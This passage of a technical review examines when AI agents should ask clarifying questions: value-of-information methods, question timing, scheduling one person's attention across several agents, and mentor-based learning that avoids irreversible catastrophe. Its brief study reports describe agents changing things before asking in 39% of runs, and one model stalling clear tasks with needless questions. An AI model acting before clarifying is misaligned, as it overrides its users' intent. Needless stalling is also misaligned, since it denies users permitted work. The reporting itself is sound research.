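Dong and colleagues use a simpler method, with a fixed set of possible intents and only questions that have a few possible answers. The model outputs a probability for each intent, predicts the answers, and then outputs new probabilities for the intents given each predicted answer. Every question has the same cost.

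### Comparison with tuned thresholds

Dong and colleagues published their tests in January 2026, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. There were four tasks:

- In a guessing game, the agent identifies one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. A correct guess is worth 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it chooses among 15 conditions, and a correct choice is worth 10.
- In flight recommendation, it sees five of a user's earlier choices and predicts which of three new flights they will prefer.
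- In online shopping, it buys a product after the researchers have removed details such as size and colour from the request.

They compared their method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They set the number of questions and the threshold to whatever worked best for each task and cost. This made the comparison demanding, because a designer wouldn't know the best settings in advance.

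Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with a largest lead of 1.36 points. The two losses came with Gemini on the combined guessing and diagnosis tasks, when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, the method scored 1.38 and the best threshold scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0.

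Their count of matches seems to include some narrow losses. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 on the combined tasks, while asking the best fixed number of questions scored 14.40. In the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while never asking scored 0.54. The results show that one rule, given the stakes and the cost of a question, performs about as well as thresholds tuned separately for each case, though they don't show that it is always best.

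Two sample dialogues show the effect of the stakes. In the animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions with the right animal, at 55% confidence, while an agent with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions. In the diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in the wrong condition, while the new method continued to question 13 and found the right one.

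### What REVOIR's tests found

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published their results in September 2026. One of their tests was ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent prepares meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Using Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, the meals REVOIR prepared satisfied 59% of preferences for types of user it had seen examples of and 56% for new types. A version of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

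REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, partly because its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 50% to 52% of preferences, about the same as always asking, but with one-eleventh as many questions. This result is still better than the fine-tuned model's, and is a fairer measure of how much the choice of questions contributes.

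The other test used ambiguous factual questions. With the largest word limits, REVOIR on Llama-3.1-8B asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first response was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. A version that maximised information gain went from 9.1 questions to 8.5 questions plus 1.7 corrections. It could not calculate that a correction might burden the user less than another question.

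The gains in correctness were modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, answering immediately scored 0.49, REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55, and an agent that had been shown the right answer scored 0.62. The best score without seeing the answer was 0.56. It came from generating 20 attempts at each step and taking a majority vote on whether to ask, which used more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR.

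More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at asking questions. GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

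When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it often dealt with ambiguity by listing every plausible answer, such as the actors in four versions of the Santa film. It scored higher than any method that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise length. Listing every answer may work well for factual questions, but not for an agent booking a flight, which has to choose one.

Other studies show agents making both kinds of mistake. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks where the right first step was to ask a question. In 39% of 495 runs, the agent changed something before asking. On tasks with clear instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 17% of runs because it stopped to ask an unnecessary question, compared with 3% for Gemini 3 Flash. *EA-Bench* (2026) found that imperfect instructions can greatly reduce success on easy tasks. The effect is harder to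 see on hard tasks because some models fail all of them even with complete instructions.

### Questions about tool parameters

The method of Suri and colleagues treats a parameter as certain if its value is known. If the parameter has n possible values, the method gives a guess a 1/n chance of being right. It rates a question by how much the answer should raise the probability that the agent's best guess is the correct tool call. It counts every wrong call as equally bad, so a mistake with the contract would count the same as one with the lunch menu.

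Its cost term is also unusual because it is zero for the first question about a parameter and rises with each further question about the same one. This prevents repetition but does not account for the interruption itself. A separate rule stops the questions when the gain from the best remaining one would be less than a tenth of the current probability of being right.

Suri and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, on 716 requests about documents, cars, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, the GPT-4o version got 59.7% of tool calls completely right with 1.39 questions per task, compared with 55.7% and 2.56 questions for the strongest alternative. The "7–39%" improvement in their summary is relative, and the 39% is a comparison with the weakest alternative. On requests that already contained everything the agent needed, where the ideal number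 of questions was zero, their method still asked an average of 1.08, about half as many as the other methods.

### When an answer is most useful

An agent that starts work before asking may waste effort on the wrong task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measured the value of the information separately from the skill of asking. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2.

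The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

| Missing information | Known from the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
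| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the MCP-Atlas tasks, learning the goal was very useful at the start and almost useless after the halfway point. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer in the second half leaves the agent worse off than no answer. This did not hold for the code repairs, where even very late answers helped. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little, but a rise from 46% to 71% is large enough to take seriously.

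Their theory may explain the difference. If a share C of the agent's actions so far depended on the missing information, an answer can be worth at most 1 − C times its original value, because the agent can't undo those actions. In the contract example, an answer worth 9 at the start would be worth at most 0.9 once C reached 90%, which is less than the cost of the question. But a coding agent can often rewrite its work, so a late answer loses less of its value.

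The researchers also let three of the models decide whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each on a benchmark of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, so asking more often did not guarantee success. An AI system should ask questions about the goal, at least, within its first few actions.

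### Questions that help only in combination

All three methods for choosing questions look one question ahead. Suppose there are two people named Alex and two drafts of the contract, and all four combinations are equally likely. Sending the right draft to the right person is worth 10, any mistake is worth −20, and sending nothing is worth 0. Without more information, the agent should send nothing. If it learns only which Alex the user means, it still has a 50% chance of sending the wrong draft, so sending is worth −5 and it should still send nothing. Asking about Alex first therefore appears to be worth 0, or −1 after subtracting the cost of the question, and the same is true of asking about the draft first.

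An agent that looks only one question ahead will never ask and will get 0, although asking both questions would get it 10 − 2 = 8. As with the car that stopped learning, no single response can change the agent's choice. A simple remedy is to let the agent also consider combined questions, such as "Which Alex, and which draft?"

Suri and colleagues state in an appendix that questions have diminishing returns, which would make this problem less serious. But their argument is about uncertainty measured by entropy, while their method measures the probability of a correct call. In the example, the first answer raises that probability from 25% to 50% and the second raises it to 100%, so the returns increase. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR is short-sighted and call for efficient ways to look several steps ahead.

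### Wrong probabilities and misused answers

The net value of asking also depends on a language model's probability estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent assigns a 97% probability to its choice of which Alex should get the contract, but choices with that estimate are right only 70% of the time. It calculates that a perfect answer would add 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, which is less than the cost of 1, so it sends the contract without asking. Its average reward is 1, but it would have been 9 if the agent had asked and received a perfect answer.

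Dong and colleagues found that stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less accurate for diagnoses, where mistakes mattered more. At a question cost of 0.20, their method did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, a rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than never asking, so unless the result was bad luck, Gemini must have overestimated what its questions would achieve.

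Another weakness of REVOIR's scores is that a rating from 0 to 10 isn't a probability. Two intents rated 9 and 6 get weights of 60% and 40%, even if the first is ten times as likely. And if the true intent isn't among the five the model proposes, none of the simulated users will have it, so the agent may find no reason to ask.

An agent can also get a good answer and use it badly. If it sends the contract to the right person only 80% of the time after being told who that is, the outcome is worth 4 on average, and the answer adds 3 instead of 9. Huang and colleagues measure what a question is worth to a particular agent by starting several runs from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden intent. In some runs the agent asks, and in the others it carries on as it normally would. The difference in average results is the value of the question, which they use to train both the agent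 and a small program that decides when to ask.

In their tests with the small model Qwen3-4B, published in October 2026, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings. They also tried a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues, which raised the score on a travel task from 27% to 49% but lowered it on another task from 49% to 39%. With a model this small, using estimated values can evidently lower scores as well as raise them. Measuring the values directly requires replaying the same conversation many times, which is possible with a simulated user but hardly with a real one.

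### Simulated users

The main results in all these studies come from simulated users or prepared answers, and most of the models are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models may be better at guessing what users want, but that wouldn't show how real people respond to questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against nine people, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The simulation agreed with the human verdict in 72 of 89 conversations. It was stricter than the people, who would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. In six of those 10, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated one, sometimes because the answer was good enough and sometimes because they hadn't noticed it was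 wrong. Acting first is risky when mistakes are hard to notice, because the user may never correct them.

They also made the simulated user inattentive, so that 20% of replies were something like "just go with your best guess". REVOIR still had the most correct answers when its first response was final. But the test did not include confident wrong answers, which inattentive people may also give.

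Dong and colleagues also assume that every question has the same cost, and acknowledge that the real burden on a person is harder to model. Under this assumption, an agent would interrupt busy people as often as people on a break, but in the office study by Nanavati and colleagues, frequent requests put off only the busy people.

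## Several agents sharing one person

When one person oversees several agents, a question from one agent also delays any others waiting for help, so the cost of asking depends on which other agents are waiting. Overseeing several agents is no longer unusual. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

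Suppose five agents are stuck, each with one question, and the person takes two minutes on average to answer each question. If the first agent asks something it could have looked up, the other four each wait two minutes longer, or eight minutes in total. An agent that plans only for itself ignores that delay when deciding whether to ask.

### Searching, working or asking

Wang and colleagues include this cost by planning for all the agents together. To complete its task, each agent must get one missing fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, and finish the work that doesn't depend on that fact. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of this work, or wait.

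An agent can also send the person a question, and carry on searching or working while the question is open. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with probability a, and then answers at most one question. A central controller makes all the decisions, including whose question the person answers. There are four costs:

- The **delay cost** d applies in every period in which a task is unfinished, and is higher for urgent tasks.
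- The **search cost** c covers computation and the use of tools.
- The **notification cost** n applies when an agent sends a question, because the message interrupts the person.
- The **answer cost** r applies when the person replies.

The last two are separate because a question that the agent withdraws in time has interrupted the person but needs no answer.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let p be the probability that they do, and g the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next one succeeds:

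**q(k) = p g (1 − g)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − g)ᵏ]**

With p = 0.6 and g = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and to 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

### When to stop searching

For a single agent that has finished its other work, two limits on the number of failed searches describe the best policy. One applies after the agent has asked. While the person is unavailable, a successful search saves the answer cost and the rest of the wait, which lasts 1/a periods on average. The agent should therefore keep searching as long as

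q(k) × (r + d/a) > c

Suppose the delay and answer costs are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. A successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The agent gives up after five failures.

The other limit determines how many searches must fail before the agent asks. It depends on the notification cost, which the agent can still avoid:

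| Notification cost | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

Searching before asking has a 30% chance of avoiding the notification cost, n. But it also gives up the 50% chance of an immediate answer, which adds 0.48 to the expected cost. Asking at once is therefore better if 0.3n is below 0.48, meaning n is below about 1.6. When n is 60, the agent makes a sixth search before asking, although it would stop after five if it had already asked.

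### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

The costs explain why, in the earlier example, an idle agent should search but an agent with other work should ask. Let the delay, notification and answer costs each be 1 and the search cost be 0.1. The person is available half the time, the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, and a single search shows whether they do.

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
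|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

For the idle agent, searching first costs 1.1, including one period of delay. The search fails half the time, and each failure adds 1 for the notification, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait, so the expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1.

If the agent has one unit of work left, a successful search is less useful because the work still takes another period. Asking first now has the lower cost, but the person then has a 75% chance of having to answer, up from 50%.

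This plan relies on the option to withdraw a question. If the person is unavailable, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the fact. Without that option, asking first would cost 4, so the agent would search first at a cost of 3.60. The option lowers the cost to 3.55 but raises the demand on the person. Tasks finish sooner and agents search less, which saves 0.80, while notifications and answers cost 0.75 more.

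Asking few questions is thus weak evidence that a system uses people's attention well. But asking first saves the system only about 1%, while the person answers 50% more questions, so the result depends on an accurate estimate of the answer cost. If an answer costs the person more than 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should search first.

The effects also occur in other settings. Wang and colleagues found that when agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The option to withdraw lowered the cost in all of them and also increased the number of answers in 19% to 40%.

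### Why no fixed priority score is always right

When several questions are waiting, a simple method is to give each one a score based on its own task, such as its urgency or the chance that a search will succeed, and have the person answer the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal, using an example with three tasks:

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
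|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search shows whether the records contain the fact. A search costs 0.01, a notification costs 0.05, and an answer costs 0.05.

With only A and B, the person can answer A while B's agent searches. The first period costs 5 for delay, 0.1 for the question and 0.01 for the search. B then has a 90% chance of still needing an answer, which costs 1.1, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. Answering B while A's agent searches has an expected cost of 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135, so the person should answer A first.

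Adding C raises the cost of the first period to 5.61, and C always needs an answer. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting. If the person answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own fact and leave the person free for C:

- **A first:** 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.65
- **B first:** 5.61 + 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 7.36

Here 2.2 is the cost of answering B and then C, 5.2 the cost of answering A and then C, and 0.6 the cost of answering C alone. The person should now answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A score computed from each task alone can't give the right order in both cases, because it would rank A and B the same way each time.

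Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random cases of this type, adding a third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% and changed which question the person should answer first in 0.8%. A good score would therefore usually identify the right question to answer first, but it doesn't determine whether the other agents should search or ask.

### Pricing the person's time in pairs

Solving the full problem exactly is practical only for a few tasks, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. The **Pairwise Coordination Policy** of Wang and colleagues solves many small problems instead. For each task i, it calculates Vᵢ, the lowest expected cost if the task had a person to itself. For each pair, it calculates Vᵢⱼ, the lowest expected cost if the two tasks shared one person. The difference is the pairwise price of shared attention:

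**Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ**

Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time, and the agents' delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. The person should answer the more urgent question first. This makes the other agent wait two more periods on average, which adds 2 × 1 = 2 to its expected delay cost.

The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding all the single-task and pairwise costs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain unresolved. In the three-task example, at most two questions remain after any first answer, so the policy correctly answers B first.

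The policy's cost is at most twice the optimum when no remaining search can succeed, so every missing fact has to come from the person. The proof uses two lower bounds on the optimal cost, one based on the work left and the other on the queue for answers. The policy's cost never exceeds their sum, which is at most twice the optimum. When searches can still succeed, there is no general guarantee. Wang and colleagues give a way to check a particular case, but it takes about as much computation as solving that case exactly.

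Considering agents only in pairs can miss a bottleneck. Suppose twelve agents each have nine units of work left, and the person is always available. The person can answer any two agents before they run out of work, so every pairwise price is zero at first. But the person cannot answer all twelve in time. If the policy postponed questions whenever answering now and later seemed equally good, the total cost would be 163 instead of the optimal 114. The policy therefore breaks ties by having the person answer now, which is optimal here.

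### How well the policy performed

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, where they could also calculate the optimum:

| Policy | Mean excess over optimal cost | Largest excess | Mean saving from using the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Plan each task as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
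| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to three simple rules. Two of these never search, and the third never asks while it still has work to do. Planning each task separately is a much stronger baseline and achieves most of the improvement. Accounting for the queue matters more when more agents share the person. The average saving from doing so, compared with separate planning, rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. With 48 tasks, the policy needs 48 single-task and 1,128 two-task calculations, which a personal computer completed in 1.3 seconds.

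In a case study, language-model agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol each had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within an unstated time limit. A search returned six documents, most of them decoys such as drafts and outdated versions. A script played the person. Each of the four settings had ten cases, with four agents per case. The agents made no mistakes, recognising all 91 successful searches and rejecting all 276 sets of documents that lacked the real limit.

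The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though two other policies matched it in one. It helped most when the person was available only a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. A search had a 24% chance of success, and success would save an agent planning for itself at most 0.5 + 1/0.25 = 4.5, so the search was worth at most 1.08 to that agent, less than it cost. But if four agents are waiting, their combined wait averages 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 40 periods, and removing one question cuts it to 24. That makes the search worth about 4 to the group.

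The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per case in this setting, while separate planning made none. It saved 11.2% on average, but this could easily be chance, since there were only ten cases and the standard deviation was 27.2%. A simulation of 5,000 cases provides better evidence, with an expected saving of 9.4%. The agents were always right and the person was a script, so the case study provides little evidence of how the policy would perform with errors or with real people.

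### Sharing an operator among robots

Researchers studied the same problem in robot fleets before language-model agents were common. If task durations with and without help are known in advance, it becomes a scheduling problem. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) solves this version with integer programming.

In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) model delivery robots that may get stuck at random on the way and stay stuck until an operator helps. They treat the fleet as a **restless bandit**, a problem in which a limited resource has to be divided among processes that keep changing whether or not they receive it.

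The method gives each robot a **Whittle index**. If a robot had to pay a charge for each period of an operator's help, its index would be the charge at which having help now and going without it were equally good. A higher index therefore means that the robot has more to gain from help. The operators help the robots with the highest positive indexes. The method can calculate each index separately, so adding a robot doesn't change the others' indexes.

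The index makes sense only if a higher charge for help never makes help worthwhile for a robot in a situation where it wasn't before. Dahiya and colleagues derived a simple test for this property. At one setting of the weight on future costs, 940 of 1,000 random problems had the property but only 452 passed the test, so the test rejects many problems that the method could handle. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the method's cost stayed within about 13% of the optimum.

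A Whittle index scores each robot separately, and the three-task example shows that no such score is always optimal. The two models also differ in that a stuck robot can't free itself, whereas an agent with an open question can look for the answer and leave the queue. Wang and colleagues did not test a Whittle index, so their results don't show how much the pairwise calculation adds to a good index.

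Both methods assume that the controller knows how good the human is. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets robots bid for the operator. At each step, a robot's bid is its expected reward with the operator's help minus its expected reward without it, and the operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid. The robots share a belief about the operator's skill and update it after every attempt, so each robot learns from the help the others receive.

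A robot that bids only for its own benefit undervalues this learning. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be skilled, succeeding 90% of the time, or unskilled, succeeding 10% of the time. The robots succeed alone 60% of the time. One robot has a task worth 1, and another will soon have a task worth 20. Asking the operator to do the small task yields 0.1 less on average than doing it alone, so the first robot wouldn't bid. But if the operator succeeds, their chance of success on the large task rises to 82%, and the second robot should ask for help. If the operator fails, the second robot should work alone. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected value of the large task rises from 12 to 14.2. Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the reward for help that reduces uncertainty about the operator.

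In a simulation with four robots and an operator of unknown skill, the bidding scheme had an average reward of −132, compared with −200 for the index method. The gap shows how much reward can be lost by relying on wrong success rates, but it doesn't show that bidding is better when the rates are known. The scheme is also slow, since each robot had two minutes to calculate each bid, and it assumes that the operator's skill stays the same. Each robot calculates its bid as if the operator were always available to it, so the bids, like separate planning, leave out the reward lost to queueing.

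### Known probabilities and correct answers

The pairwise policy, by contrast, accounts for the queue but learns nothing about the person. It requires estimates of how often the person is available, how likely the records are to hold each fact, and how likely a search is to find it. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, such as half the true probability that the records held the fact, its mean excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%. In the worst single case, the cost was about 10% above the optimum.

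That worst case came from underestimating the person's availability by 20 percentage points. With this error, planning each task separately did better on average, at 0.53% above the optimum. Separate planning normally leads to too many requests for help, while expecting long waits leads to more searching, so the two errors probably partly cancelled out.

The model also treats availability as independent of what the agents do. If frequent requests make people less willing to help, as they did with busy people in the study by Nanavati and colleagues, a design that sends more questions because withdrawing them is easy could make the person less available to all the agents. People also tend to check in for a while and answer several questions at once, so it would help to have questions ready when they arrive.

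The assumption that every answer and every successful search is correct matters just as much. In the earlier example with one unit of work left, asking first costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.60. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and costs 10 to put right. Each answer then costs 1 more on average, which raises the total to 4.30 for asking first and 4.10 for searching first, so the agent should search first. If instead the records are wrong that often and the person is reliable, the totals are about 3.80 for asking first and 4.10 for searching first, and asking first is clearly better. The agent also can't act on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong, although for many tasks that would cost less than asking or searching.

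The policy can arrange the queue but can't change the number of tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. If the agents exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

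## Errors that cannot be undone

The planning models described so far require the chance of an error and the resulting loss for every risky action. A delivery company can estimate both for a damaged parcel, but a coding agent that might erase the only copy of someone's research may know neither. It can't find out by trying the action, because that could erase the research.

If asking for help costs 4 and the helper never errs, the system should ask on a single decision when the risk of error exceeds 0.2% for a loss of 2,000, or 0.0002% for a loss of 2 million. Nobody can say which loss figure is right for ten years of lost work, but the choice determines whether the system should ask when the risk falls between those two thresholds.

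The expected loss may be infinite. Suppose an unfamiliar command does damage of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Similarly, Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* that if losses can grow with unfamiliarity and very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a system that always acts on its first opportunity can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best policy.

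A system can't safely learn how often an action causes an irreversible error by trying it and counting failures. To be 95% confident that the action fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the system needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the true rate is one in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once during those attempts.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the system restarts periodically or can always return to an earlier state. Some of it measures only how well a system does from its present state onward. By that measure, a system in Hell is performing optimally,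 because all its actions there are equally good.

### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

A system that can ask someone doesn't have to learn which action is fatal by taking it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a model on this idea that needs no price for a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable error. At each step, the agent observes its situation x and either chooses an action or asks a **mentor**, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μ of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs,

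**μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T**

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. With a risk of 0.1% per step, that chance is 37% after 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 steps, so a low average risk is not enough.

The agent never observes the payoffs and gets all its information from the mentor's answers. In reality, people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Two quantities measure its performance. The first is the number of requests, which should be **sublinear**, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew as the square root of the number of steps, there would be 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the share of steps with a request would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

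The second quantity is **regret**, defined here as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Learning theory usually requires only sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per step approaches zero. A system with 1,000 fatal accidents in a million steps would meet that standard if its accident rate kept falling toward zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

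To act without asking every time, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. The assumption that allows this is **local generalization**. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × distance between x and x′

for some constant K. Suppose K is 0.01 per metre, and an operator told the delivery robot to cross when a van stood 20 metres away. With a van at 21 metres, following the old answer adds at most one percentage point to the risk of doing what the operator would do now. At 5 metres the limit is 15 points, and the robot should ask again.

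### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks for help at a sublinear rate can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, with K equal to 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent has no answer for at least 9,000 of the sections and has to guess there, so it is wrong in about 45% of all steps. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. The result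 holds even if the agent knows K and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

The mentor's behaviour in this example follows no rule that a learner could learn from observation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the **VC dimension**, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. The VC dimension is 1 for policies of the form "cross if the van is more than d metres away", because any such policy that crosses at 10 metres also crosses at 20.

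The result holds for a finite VC dimension if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on particular cases. If an adversary can pick every situation, the result requires a finite **Littlestone dimension**, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This number is infinite for the crossing policies, because the adversary can keep choosing a distance in the middle of the range where d might still lie.

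### The algorithm and its bounds

The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight. At each step:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
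3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The random requests limit how many mistakes the agent makes, where a mistake is any action that differs from the mentor's. The similarity test limits the harm from each one, because the mentor took the same action in a situation close by. The bound on total regret is the product of the two. When a single number describes the situation, the bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

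| Planned steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 32 million |

The agent in the second row makes more mistakes but runs a smaller total risk. The rows describe two agents planned to serve for different lengths of time, and the one planned to serve longer applies a stricter similarity test from its first step. The difference therefore doesn't mean that risk goes away as an agent gains experience.

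When n numbers describe the situation, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps. For n = 10, this factor is still 0.52 after a million steps and reaches 0.1 only after 10²¹ steps.

### Earning reward as well

An agent could avoid every catastrophe in this model and still be useless, because the model doesn't reward it for finishing a job. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no restarts, while keeping both its regret and its requests for help sublinear. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even when the MDP has infinitely many states.

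Regret now means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses reward at every later step. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

Many existing algorithms learn to predict a correct action if they see the answer after every step. The first reduction adapts such an algorithm to occasional feedback. The agent asks for help in about k of T steps, chosen at random, and trains the algorithm only on those answers. This multiplies the number of mistakes by at most about T/k. If the original algorithm makes at most five mistakes and the agent asks in a tenth of steps, the new bound is about 50.

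**From few mistakes to no catastrophe.** The second reduction adds the similarity test. It works with any learner that makes few enough mistakes, whereas the 2024 proof covered only one algorithm.

**From no catastrophe to high reward.** The third reduction does not change the algorithm. If the reward for each step is at most 1, a mistake can lose at most the reward of the remaining steps. An added 1% risk over a million steps can therefore lose about 10,000 of a possible million. In general, the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model.

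The last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular sets of states. If regret is small for all of them, the agent's path stays statistically close to the mentor's. The argument requires transition probabilities to change gradually between similar states.

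Both final bounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Again leaving out constants and logarithms, the requests come to:

| Numbers describing the state | Requests in 1 million steps | Steps before requests fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
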